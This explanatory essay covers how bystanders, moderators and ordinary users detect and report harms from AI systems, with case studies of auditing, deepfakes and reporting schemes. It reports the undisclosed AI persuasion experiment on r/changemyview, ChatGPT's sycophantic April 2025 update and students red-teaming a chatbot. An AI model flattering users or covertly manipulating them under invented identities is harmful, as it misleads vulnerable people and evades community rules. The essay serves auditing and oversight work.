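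Estimates of how often bystanders help vary widely. *How Are Bystanders Involved in Cyberbullying?* cites studies in which 68% of people noticed cyberbullying but only 10% directly intervened. By contrast, Lancaster University's *Bystanders will intervene to help victims of aggressive public disputes* describes a study of 219 arguments and assaults caught on video in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. Someone was more likely to help when more bystanders were present. Bystanders intervened in nine out of ten of these conflicts, according to PsyPost, although the researchers counted gestures as small as a calming touch.

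These results are closer than they look, because the 10% counts people and the nine out of ten counts incidents. If each of n witnesses has the same probability p of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them helps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each witness has a 10% chance of helping the victim and decides independently, the chance that at least one helps is 10% with one witness, 41% with five and 88% with 20. So a fake image that five of the maker's friends pass around is much less likely to reach a teacher than one that the whole class has seen, even if the pupils are equally brave in both cases. Real witnesses don't decide independently, though. Each may feel less responsible as the audience grows, and so be less likely to help, and a group of close friends may all keep quiet for a shared reason.

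### Stepping in against online hate

Online hate is a useful comparison for AI because the bystanders are often strangers who use the same product. Costello, Hawdon and Cross (2017), in *Virtually Standing Up or Standing By?*, surveyed 647 American internet users aged 15 to 36 about how they responded when people were mean or offensive on social networks. About 10% said they frequently told the attacker to stop, and 14% said they frequently defended the person or group under attack. More than a quarter said they never told an attacker to stop, and a fifth said they never defended anyone.

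Respondents who felt close to family and friends, or to an online community, stepped in more often. Those who had been targets of hate themselves also stepped in more often, and this was the strongest association in the survey. Higher collective efficacy was also associated with stepping in, with an odds ratio of 2.18 for each point on a four-point scale. The article describes this as being more than twice as likely to act, but the ratio applies to odds rather than probabilities. Someone with a 30% chance of stepping in frequently would have about a 48% chance if their score were one point higher.

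Collective efficacy in Costello and colleagues' study is also very different from Sampson's concept. They measured it by asking how often respondents saw other people tell attackers to stop or defend their victims. Those questions cover what others did, but not trust or what people expect of one another. The questions about respondents' own behaviour were worded almost identically. A person who seldom comes across abuse might answer "never" to both sets, so the answers could correlate even if nobody had influenced anybody.

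*Defending Others Online* (2023), a later survey, addresses part of this problem. It asked 958 Americans aged 18 to 26 similar questions and accounted for how often they saw hateful material. People who saw others step in still did so more often themselves. The researchers had expected people to step in less where they saw website administrators deleting offensive comments, since someone official was already dealing with it, but they found no significant link in either direction. This is mildly reassuring for schools and platforms that worry that official action makes everyone else passive.

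Both surveys are cross-sectional, though, and people who like to think of themselves as defenders may remember more defending, both by themselves and by others. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing who sees somebody step in.

Jia and Schumann (2025), in *Tackling hate speech online*, recruited 250 adults in Britain and analysed the answers of 246. Each participant read a short thread in which one user posted something and a second replied with racist abuse of Chinese people. For four of the five groups, a third user then responded by correcting the abuser, calling on others to intervene, changing the subject or insulting the abuser. The fifth group saw no response to the abuse. Participants in all five groups rated how likely they were to do eight things, such as reporting the abuse, comforting the victim or scrolling on.

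Seeing a third user respond had no overall effect on what people said they would do. When that user changed the subject, participants became more inclined to ignore the abuse, by about half a point on a five-point scale. Jia and Schumann suggest that participants may have taken the change of subject as a sign that the abuse wasn't serious. With about 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects, so an encouraging word might still have a small effect.

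These were only stated intentions, which can change. When the researchers reminded participants partway through that their answers were confidential and let them revise them, participants became more willing to educate the abuser and less willing to agree with him. One would expect confidentiality to have the opposite effect. Arató and colleagues also relied on stated intentions when they gave 314 Hungarian pupils a series of invented cyberbullying incidents. In almost every version, pupils were most likely to say they would ignore the incident or comfort the victim. Intentions do have some predictive value, as *To Help or Not to Help* found that Chinese students who intended to intervene in cyberbullying were more likely to do so. But most of the 49 reports in the review by Wang and colleagues rely on what people say about themselves, usually at a single point in time.

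For *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2016), Kevin Munger found 242 white men on Twitter who had directed a racial slur at another user, and he randomly assigned most of them to receive a rebuke from an account he controlled. The message reminded the man that his language hurt real people. The accounts had cartoon portraits of either a white man or a black man, and either a handful of followers or just over 500. Munger then counted how often each man used the slur over the next two months.

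Only the rebuke from a white man with many followers made a significant difference. In the first week, the men who received it used the slur about 0.26 fewer times a day than the men who received no rebuke. Over the whole month the difference was 0.11 a day, and after two months it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Munger estimates that the 50 men in this group, who each received one short message, used the slur 186 fewer times in a month.

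Among the 84 men who showed their real name or face, no version of the message reduced the slurs, and those rebuked by a black man with few followers used them more. Munger had expected the men who hid their identity to be the ones who didn't care. He warns against reading much into this, because the men had chosen how anonymous to be and may have differed in other ways.

This is the best evidence here that an ordinary person's word can change somebody's behaviour online, but it is narrow. It covers one slur on one platform in 2015, and the "high-status" accounts owed their standing to followers that Munger had bought. The rebuke also worked on a person who cared what a certain kind of stranger thought of him. A chatbot doesn't belong to any group whose good opinion it could lose, so a rebuke from even a popular user won't make it behave better towards the next user. Bystanders can still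 rebuke people who misuse AI against each other.

### Sexual deepfakes of classmates

A pupil can use a "nudify" app to turn an ordinary photo of a classmate into a fake nude within minutes. This is probably the AI harm that most resembles trouble on a street, because the maker, the victim and many of the witnesses know each other.

About one in ten American teenagers knows of a sexual deepfake of someone in their school or social circle. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), by Thorn, a non-profit that fights child sexual exploitation, found that 10% of teenagers personally knew a target and 6% had been targets themselves. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 44% had seen sexual content they believed to be AI-generated. Of those, 24%, or roughly 11% of all the teenagers surveyed, had seen images of themselves or people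 they knew. The report also cites a Center for Democracy & Technology finding that 12% of high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school.

A much higher figure also circulates from CDT (2024), an earlier poll by the same centre that asked about deepfakes of any kind. In that poll, 40% of students and 29% of teachers knew of a deepfake of someone connected with their school. Parents were less aware than either group, so the adults who could do most about a deepfake are less likely than students to have heard of it.

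In some cases, only the person who made a deepfake nude may know it exists. Education Week reports that 27% of the young people who admitted making such images said they had kept them to themselves. When the images do spread, it is often out of adults' sight. Among teenagers who had shared AI-generated sexual content or knew someone who had, 48% told Common Sense Media that it was shared in private group chats and 55% said it was shared in disappearing posts. But 37% said people had shared it in conversations at school, where at least other pupils could notice.

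The second of Latané and Darley's steps should be easier. Of the teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content, 82% thought that making it without the person's permission should be illegal. But 23% thought it less harmful than real pornography because no one gets hurt. A boy who believes this may recognize an AI-generated sexual image and still not think that anyone needs his help.

When teenagers come across AI-generated sexual content, 48% typically try to forget about it and move on, 42% block or unfollow the person who shared it, and 30% report it to the platform. These figures cover all such content, including fake celebrities and cartoon characters, and scrolling past an advert is sensible. Pupils may well do more when they recognise the girl in the picture. The survey didn't offer confronting the maker as an answer, so it can't show how many do. Blocking him is the closest option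 to a rebuke, and it may have little effect on him if his other friends stay.

Few pupils take the matter to school. Of those who had seen such content, 48% would feel comfortable talking to close friends about something disturbing and 42% to parents, but only 13% to a teacher or school counsellor, and 19% would tell nobody. Younger pupils are more comfortable talking to their parents (57% of those aged 13 and 14, compared with 33% of those aged 15 to 17). Only a fifth of all the teenagers had discussed AI-generated sexual content with a trusted adult, and a third wanted to but didn't know how to begin. These figures may overstate how many would seek help, as Gallagher (2025), in *Deepfake Nudes*, notes that teenagers in Thorn's research sought help less often than they had assumed they would.

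How a school handles one case will affect whether pupils report the next. At Westfield High School in New Jersey, boys used an app in 2023 to make fake nudes of more than 30 girls. The school temporarily suspended one boy, and the girls had to keep attending classes with the others. A Louisiana middle school expelled a girl for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making such images of her and her friends. In Iowa, where boys had targeted about 50 classmates, one girl found their glances in the corridors so disturbing that she eventually switched to online school, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them*. These cases made the news because they went badly, so they are poor evidence of what schools usually do. But a pupil who has heard about the Louisiana case could reasonably conclude that confronting the maker is her riskiest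 option.

The Decoder points out that tougher penalties could stop pupils from coming forward, because the culprit is often a classmate or a friend. A school that wants reports has to take the images seriously enough for victims to think reporting is worthwhile, without making pupils feel that they are sending a friend to prison. When Common Sense Media asked what would make teenagers more likely to tell an adult, 59% said knowing that the adult would understand and 53% said knowing that the adult wouldn't blame them. A school could promise both before deciding on a punishment. It can also tell pupils that platforms in the United States must legally take such images down.

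Munger's result suggests that the maker's friends might also help. Those in his group chat are often the first to see the image and perhaps the only people whose contempt he would mind. One popular boy telling him to delete it might achieve more than a school assembly. Nobody seems to have tested this with deepfakes, and on Twitter the effect faded within two months. Deleting one copy also doesn't remove other copies or stop people from using the app.

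### Volunteer moderators

Volunteer moderators of online communities have agreed rules and the power to enforce them, which pupils and app users mostly lack. Moderators look after a space with a clear boundary, where members can read the rules and moderators can remove whatever breaks them. This is the form of AI oversight most like a neighbourhood's. A moderator has more power over a comment than a neighbour has over a teenager on the corner, but no power over the AI system that wrote the comment.

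Volunteer editors on the English-language Wikipedia usually discuss an article for about a week before it is deleted. This process works poorly against chatbots, because someone can generate an article in a minute that takes several people hours to check. In August 2025 the editors agreed to allow "speedy deletion" of pages that an AI model had evidently written and no human had properly reviewed. An administrator, who is an experienced editor with extra powers, can delete such a page without a discussion.

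The rule depends on a few signs that are hard to dispute. One is text meant for the person who typed the request, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article." Another is a reference to a book or paper that doesn't exist. A bland or pompous style is not enough, because plenty of people write that way unaided. The editors made the second step, interpretation, nearly automatic, because even people who disagree about AI in general can agree that a cited book doesn't exist.

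In November 2025, Wikipedia's editors went further and adopted a guideline against using large language models to generate new articles from scratch. In March 2026 they widened it to forbid using the models to generate or rewrite any article text. Editors may still use them to make light corrections to their own writing and to translate, provided that a person checks the result. The wider ban sets a clearer shared standard, but it is harder to enforce because careful users remove obvious signs of AI use, such as a chatbot's greeting.

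Wikipedia's editors have also influenced an AI system directly. In June 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, paused a trial of AI-written summaries at the top of articles after editors objected. Wikipedia can't function without its editors' unpaid work. Parents rarely get such a quick response from an AI chatbot company, which can easily do without one family's subscription.

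Reddit consists of many thousands of forums, called subreddits, and leaves most rules to each forum's moderators. Travis Lloyd and colleagues collected the rules of more than 300,000 public subreddits for their study *AI Rules?* (2025). Few subreddits had rules on AI, but the number that did more than doubled in about a year. Larger forums and those about art or celebrities were more likely to have such rules. Moderators often justified them by citing concerns about quality and authenticity. Forums for social support were less likely to have them, although people go there with the kinds of trouble that teenagers take to chatbots.

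A written rule shows what the moderators want, but not whether members agree or whether anyone can enforce it. Lloyd and two other researchers also interviewed 15 Reddit moderators about AI-written posts. The moderators had no reliable detector and judged posts, slowly and imprecisely, by their style and the account's behaviour. The paper's title, *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, quotes one of the moderators.

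### The experiment on r/changemyview

The subreddit r/changemyview, which had about 3.8 million members, shows how much a well-run community can miss. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue them out of it. If a comment changes their mind, they award its writer a point called a delta. The rules forbid undisclosed AI-written comments, and the moderators call the forum "a decidedly human space".

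Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on the forum to see how well AI could change people's minds. Some accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used an AI model to guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them.

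The forum met nearly all of the theory's conditions. It had a boundary, a known rule, moderators who enforced it, and members who came to challenge each other's arguments. But the moderators learned about the AI comments only in March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them. In a draft of their results, the researchers said that no user had ever raised the concern that AI had written the comments. Similarly, in Munger's earlier experiment, only three of the 242 men accused his much cruder accounts of being bots. Reddit said afterwards that its own software had detected many of the researchers' fake accounts.

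The draft also reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones. The researchers never published the study, so that figure deserves caution. If it is even roughly right, members were rewarding the comments that broke their rule. The violations were hard to recognise because the comments looked like good contributions.

Once the moderators knew, they complained to the university, asked it to prevent publication, and told the members in a long public post on 26 April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first declined to block publication, arguing that the risks to users had been small and the findings mattered. After several days of public criticism, the researchers decided not to publish,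 and the university promised stricter review of such studies, including coordination with the communities involved. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

The moderators got an answer because the people responsible had identified themselves and worked for an institution with an ethics committee and a reputation to protect. A fraudster or a political campaign could run the same accounts and would have no reason to write to the moderators afterwards.

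## How ordinary users find faults in AI systems

Users can investigate AI systems, and they sometimes find faults that the company's own tests missed. In an everyday audit, users detect, make sense of or question a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) named this practice and collected 15 cases of it, involving products from image search to credit cards.

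A full audit by users has four stages, though many audits don't complete them all. Somebody notices a problem, usually by accident, and tells other people about it. They suggest explanations and test them, and finally somebody, normally the company, fixes the problem.

### The picture that Twitter kept cropping

In September 2020 the researcher Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to fit its feed, and the cropped version showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He swapped the two halves of the picture and posted it again, but Twitter still showed only him. Shen and colleagues suspect that he noticed the crop because he was already thinking about racial bias in Zoom.

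Thousands of people tested how Twitter cropped images for previews. One user posted a long picture with Barack Obama and the senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. To test whether this was because of McConnell's red tie and Obama's blue one, the user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background and the contrast, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer told them that the tool did not use facial recognition. Few of these people knew much about algorithms, but swapping the ties was a sound experiment because it changed only one thing.

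Twitter responded on 1 October 2020 with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*. The cropping tool predicted where people would look first and centred the crop there. Before launch, Twitter had tested it on pairs of faces, with 200 trials for each pair of groups compared, and had found no racial or gender bias. The company promised a more rigorous test and less automatic cropping.

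Twitter published the results in May 2021 in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*. Compared with equal treatment, the cropping tool favoured white people over Black people by 4%, and white women over Black women by 7%.

The test before launch was probably too small to find this. Suppose that 4% means the tool chose the white face in 54 pairs out of 100, where an unbiased tool would choose it in 50. How far chance alone can move the result depends on the number of pairs, n:

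standard error = √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Researchers usually want a result about two standard errors from 50% before they rule out luck, which here means 57% or more. A tool with a true rate of 54% would score below 57% in roughly four out of five tests. Twitter would have needed about 1,200 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

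The users were right about race, although the McConnell pictures made the bias look much larger than it was. Their complaint about gender was less well supported. In January 2019, a user noticed that Twitter had cropped out the heads of both women in a picture of four AI researchers but kept both men's heads. Twitter later checked 100 pictures of women and 100 of men and found no crops centred on the body. When the tool missed the head, it picked out something like the number on a sports jersey. It also favoured women over men by 8%. But with only 100 pictures of each, the true rate of body-centred crops could still be up to about 3%, which would be a lot of pictures on a site as large as Twitter.

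Twitter stopped cropping standard-sized photos in its phone apps and concluded that people should decide how to crop their pictures. The users achieved this without knowing each other, so an everyday audit may not need the trust that neighbourhood researchers measure, though it does seem to need an audience. The 2019 complaint about women attracted only a handful of participants, although its author had about as many followers as Madland. Shen and colleagues could not establish why.

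### Why users notice what experts miss

Professional testers have to guess in advance what might go wrong. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that writes captions for pictures. After the launch, users complained that the software called mosques and synagogues "churches", an error the team hadn't anticipated.

Some faults also appear only in particular uses. A Persian-speaking engineer noticed that Google Translate turned "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. To find this fault, a tester would need to know Persian and think of writing to a grieving Lebanese family, while someone writing such a letter would come across it without looking.

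However, in nine of the 15 cases, the person who started the audit was a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur rather than a typical user. The team collected cases that its members already knew or could find in the news and on social media, so audits that nobody noticed are missing. The cases show that users can find serious faults, but not how often they succeed.

In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) asked a more varied group, 23 people aged 20 to 64, to look for harmful bias in Google Images while thinking aloud. For the next 14 days the participants kept a diary of possible harms in any system they used, and they later discussed some of them in groups. They submitted 160 diary reports, on subjects including race, age, body type, disability and religion. The researchers paid for no more than six reports per person, so at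 least 22 were unpaid.

People mostly decided where to look based on bias they had experienced or heard about, and they used the same experience to judge whether a result was harmful. Discussion helped them interpret what they found. The faults an audit finds will therefore depend on who takes part. The researchers invited every man who filled in their recruitment form and still ended up with half as many men as women. Nobody who described themselves as very conservative expressed interest.

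How much evidence users need also depends on the fault. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people as "gorillas", one example was enough, because the app should never do that. Similarly, if a chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself, one saved conversation can be enough to show that something is wrong. But showing that a search engine attaches adverts about arrest records to Black-sounding names more often than to other names takes many searches for both.

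### Tools for people without training

A user who suspects a pattern has to check far more outputs than she has time for. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool called IndieLabel to help with this and tried it on a toxicity classifier, which scores how abusive an online comment is. The user rates a small number of comments, and IndieLabel predicts how she would rate the rest, much as a film site predicts which films she will like. The classifier's training data includes ratings by many people, and if she agrees with some of them on the comments she has rated, she will probably agree with them on others. The tool then shows her the topics where the classifier differs most from her predicted ratings and helps her write a report.

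In one study, seventeen people without technical training looked for faults in a classifier that flags hateful language, using a tool that predicts a user's opinions from other people's ratings. They found faults that formal audits had already identified and others that had received little attention. The classifier missed veiled hate that reinforces a stigma and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Members of those groups are well placed to recognise both mistakes. But the tool's predictions are likely to be least accurate for users whose opinions none of the original raters shared, and these may be the users whose views are most needed.

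Generative AI has no fixed list of outputs to rate. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website for auditing Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written prompts. A user can enter two prompts and compare the pictures side by side. If she finds something harmful, she reports what she saw, whom it could harm and why, and what a better result would look like. Other users can discuss the report in a forum.

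The researchers gave 45 students at an American university 40 minutes to audit on their own, then left the forum open to them for three weeks. The students wrote 164 reports, and 17 of the students added 62 comments. One student thought the pictures of "Pakistani people" looked fine until comparing them with noticeably better ones of "Indian people". About three-quarters of the reports compared prompts in this way. A few pictures per prompt can differ by chance, so such a comparison is a reason to test further but doesn't prove bias.

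The students focused mostly on race and gender, which made up 37% and 32% of the labels they used for affected groups, even though the website showed them which subjects others had neglected.

Checking the reports by majority vote also risked missing some harms. The researchers asked 84 online workers whether they could understand why each reporter found the pictures harmful, and on average about 80% could. In a few cases, most of the workers didn't understand a harm that all the researchers did. Deng and colleagues think the reporter may have belonged to a minority with few members among the workers. A company that discarded such reports would lose knowledge it had asked users for.

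Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living then read the reports, and all of them found them useful. But they were only imagining how they would use the reports, and the study did not follow any fault through to a repair. Several said they would prioritize reports that had surprised other users. One explained that surprise shows how people would react if somebody posted the pictures on Twitter. The researchers worry that prioritizing reports this way puts a company's reputation ahead of the people it has harmed.

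### Teachers and teenagers as auditors

Some faults are visible only to people who know a particular place. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two public elementary schools in Hawai'i, where schools must teach Hawaiian language and culture. Fifteen of them had used AI in their teaching, and half of the group had come across bias in it.

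The researchers showed educators a maths puzzle that a chatbot had written for children in Honolulu, about friends picking pineapples. The educators pointed out that pineapples don't represent them and can be offensive because of the fruit's part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, though an outsider might think them a nice local touch. They would have preferred something from their pupils' lives, such as taro. One educator, who had used ChatGPT to organise traditional stories for the school year, noticed that it had mixed up the story in which Maui finds the islands with the one in which he catches the sun, a mistake few professional testers would have spotted.

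They also complained that the AI treated Hawaiian culture shallowly, took a Western view of history, and presented the culture as something from the past. They proposed tools that would flag such problems, identify the sources behind an answer, and show whether the answer reflected Western accounts or Native Hawaiian experience. General-purpose tools can already look up sources, but the educators wanted to trace a source's genealogy, which is central to Hawaiian practice.

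Zhao and colleagues conclude that users should audit as a community rather than in isolation. The schools are closer to a community than Twitter is, because the teachers share pupils and a workplace and already have standards for what children should learn. But the workshops produced designs for tools, so they can't show that teachers would find more faults with those tools than without them. The examples shown beforehand were also all about Hawaiian culture or history, which may have influenced what the teachers asked for.

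Teenagers are another obvious group to ask, since they often take up new AI products early. Zhao and colleagues review the research on young auditors, including workshops that Solyst and colleagues ran with teenagers. This research shows that young people can audit usefully, but it offers much less evidence about what tools would help them. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that racial and gender biases are among those young people identify most often, as they were for the university students who used WeAudit.

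A school could easily have a class compare AI-generated pictures of doctors and nurses. It should be much more careful about asking 14-year-olds to test what an AI companion writes about suicide, because auditors can be distressed by what they read or by having to invent harmful situations. Adults can run those tests with test accounts.

### Sharing the work with AI

AI can test a chatbot much faster than people can, but it may miss what a particular user would find harmful. Park and colleagues looked for a way to divide the work between people and AI. They asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as dangerous advice or invented product details. Each student worked for 12 minutes without AI help and 12 minutes with it, and about half had the help first. One AI assistant suggested messages to try, another flagged possible failures in the chatbot's replies, and a third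 drafted the report. The students chose which messages to send and made the final decision about what counted as a failure.

With AI help, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and students tried a wider range of approaches. Almost half the students found no failures with or without it. The students themselves decided what counted as a success, and with help they did so after seeing the AI's assessment, so they may have found more failures or been readier to call something a failure. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which ones involved AI help.

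Students showed clear signs of relying on the AI. They submitted 150 of 160 reports exactly as the AI had drafted them. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 attempts, and in 96% of those the students chose the same type of failure as the AI. Yet they counted only 51 of the 310 attempts as successes, so they can't have accepted every flag. They seem to have accepted the AI's labels and wording more readily than its judgment of whether an attempt had produced a failure.

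The chatbot and the assistants all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so the assistants may fail to flag the same kinds of harm that the chatbot fails to recognise when it answers shoppers.

This favours using AI early in an audit to supply ideas and leaving the judgement to people. A parents' group could ask an AI system for 50 ways an unhappy child might begin a conversation, send them to the chatbot being audited, and read the replies themselves. However, six students said that the AI's suggestions narrowed what they tried next. The four professionals Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to save successful attacks so they could repeat them after a repair. Parents could do the same with their 50 openings.

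### Faults that users can't find or prove

Twitter's users could build on each other's work because anyone could post the same picture and see how it was cropped. Many chatbots, however, now adapt to each user and remember earlier conversations. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems*, argues that most audits are poorly suited to such systems because they test a chatbot with no memory of the user, treat everyone in a group as harmed by the same things, and assume that what harms a person stays the same.

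Cha's paper makes an argument without new data, but examples illustrate the difficulty it describes. A mother who copies her son's message into a new account may get a harmless reply because that account lacks his months of conversation. Similarly, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers received alerts only from accounts with weeks of history. People's views of the same behaviour can also change. In one of Cha's examples, a user enjoys getting food recommendations from her own culture and later comes to see them as stereotyping.

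Cha argues that personalizing a chatbot, so that it learns what each user finds harmful, would burden some users much more than others. A person whose outlook matches the system's defaults would have little to correct. Someone from a minority might have to put up with repeated harm while the system learned, and reveal more about herself to make it stop.

Other harms don't feel like harm to the user. Cha covers only harms that users can identify themselves, which leaves out some of the most worrying effects of AI companions. A boy who loves his AI girlfriend sees nothing to report, even if he has stopped seeing his friends. Users may also enjoy a chatbot that flatters them, as ChatGPT did after the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Someone else has to notice these harms, but the people around the boy usually can't see his conversations.

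Users can't look inside the system, which matters most when they need to prove why something happened. From 2011, small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. Others on Yelp's forum thought the filter hid reviews written by people who had few friends on the site or no profile picture. Either explanation could account for the missing reviews, and the owners' lawsuits failed for lack of evidence.

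Booking.com guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that the overall score from their review was still 2.5 out of 10. They could prove this because they controlled every input to the score. The fault got little attention compared with the famous Yelp dispute, though Booking.com later changed its scoring. Shen and colleagues suggest that business owners on Yelp had their livelihoods at stake and a forum where they could organise, while Booking.com guests could only warn each other in hotel reviews. The attention a complaint gets is therefore a poor guide to whether it is true.

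It can be just as hard to tell whether a company has fixed a fault. Google announced in 2020 that it had dealt with gender stereotypes in its translations, such as the assumption that people in certain jobs are men. In 2021 users found the problem again in other languages.

### Who does the work

People who suffer a harm are often best able to recognise it, and most of them receive no pay for reporting it. Deng and colleagues recruited university students partly to avoid burdening marginalised communities with an early version of their tool. That was considerate, but it means the study provides little evidence of how well the tool works for the people it is mainly meant to serve.

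Paying users to find faults is hard to arrange. WeAudit's users tried about five sets of prompts for every report they wrote, and some who submitted few reports wrote especially valuable ones. Paying per report would leave most of that effort unpaid, while paying for time could reward people who only pretended to search. Deng and colleagues still want companies to pay for the work that reports don't show, and three of the ten professionals they interviewed saw a need for more complete ways to measure it.

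Twitter offered rewards in 2021 to people who found bias in its cropping tool. Such contests favour participants with technical skills, so Shen and colleagues suggest that ordinary users raise suspicions first and experts then test them systematically. Users could also specialise, so that some might look for faults while others tell more people about them or summarise what the group has learned. WeAudit's students specialised to some extent without being told to, as seven of the nine most active commenters had written only one or two reports.

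Cha would let people mark a harmful reply during the conversation and explain the harm only if they wanted to. They could accept or reject a description that someone with a similar experience had already written, so that each person would not have to explain the same harm again. The mark would also change how the chatbot treated that user from then on, so the user would not have to wait for the company to act on a report.

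Most of these proposals depend on the company's cooperation, so Deng and colleagues want legal protection for outsiders who test AI systems, and ways for users to organise without the company. Twitter could give up its cropping tool without much harm to its business, but the maker of an AI companion may find it much harder to give up the behaviour that keeps lonely teenagers talking to it.

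## How individual complaints become evidence about a system

ChatGPT's users complained loudly about an update in April 2025, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company had started releasing the new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they typed. Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* reports that one user who wrote about stopping their medication got the reply "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". ChatGPT complimented another user on their priorities after they described steering a trolley into several animals to save a toaster.

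People posted their conversations on X and Reddit, and others tried to get sillier or more alarming ones. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which lists user feedback among the things staff monitored that weekend. The post doesn't separate the effect of the public complaints from that of the company's own data, but OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

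### What OpenAI had missed

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had tested it with good results, both in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of ordinary users. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that the users in the trial were also more likely to come back every day. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' positive response than to the experts' doubts.

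User feedback had also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check.

So users approved of the flattery in their ratings but condemned it on social media. This may be because someone who clicks thumbs-up is rating one reply, which may be a compliment to them, while someone scrolling through X sees ChatGPT complimenting strangers on terrible ideas. If so, collecting more opinions won't reveal a fault unless people can judge the system's behaviour as well as their own conversation.

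### Why the next fault may not go viral

The update's fault was unusually easy to publicise. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that it seemed to affect everyone, whatever they used ChatGPT for, and that it was easy to turn into a funny or shocking post. Likes and reposts served as a rough count of how many people agreed. OpenAI could also fix the fault simply by going back to an older version.

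Around the same time, people on Reddit were describing severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged spiritual delusions. Many of these crises had gone on for weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them. OpenAI did not respond as decisively as it had with the rollback. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the problem was more complex, but they suspect that the format of the accounts also mattered. Reddit threads and magazine features tell one person's story at a time, which makes it harder to see a pattern in the system.

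Public complaints led OpenAI to roll back the most conspicuously flattering version of ChatGPT, but a milder form of the problem remained for months. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the version OpenAI had just restored. OpenAI didn't release a less validating default model until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died.

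### Collecting reports about one system

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, which they call aggregated individual reporting. An organisation collects people's reports about one system over time and uses them to reach a judgement about it, which can trigger action. They first published the idea in 2025. When they revised it in June 2026, they knew of no such scheme in mainstream use for AI.

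Anyone the system affects can report, including people who don't use it. For ChatGPT, they could include a user's parents or partner. In one of the proposal's sample reports, the writer says a chatbot has spent two weeks calling their partner a "chosen one", which the partner would be unlikely to report.

The organisation in charge of the reports could be the company that makes the system, a customer such as a hospital or school, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency. OpenAI could compare reports about ChatGPT with its own records and fix the problems, but it could also ignore the findings or keep them private. A charity could publish what it found, but it would know little beyond what people told it and might run out of money. Several outside projects of this kind have closed.

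The scheme has three parts:

- **Report:** a person describes a particular experience with the system, perhaps attaching the conversation.
- **Aggregation:** the administrator combines the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns.
- **Action:** certain patterns lead the administrator to do something, such as restore an older version, warn users or start a legal case.

Suppose a hospital uses AI to write up doctors' appointments. One wrong dose in the notes might be a fluke. But if many doctors report errors in the notes about medicines that patients take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its staff about those medicines and tell the company that supplies the AI what to fix.

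Statistics can also make complaints harder to dismiss. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers installed a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that the problem was worst for people who didn't speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed anything as a result.

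### Vaccines, aircraft and AI incidents

Medicine and aviation have used similar systems for decades. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Two federal health agencies run it and look for medical problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. Researchers can use a cluster of reports to decide what to investigate, but the cluster doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the problem.

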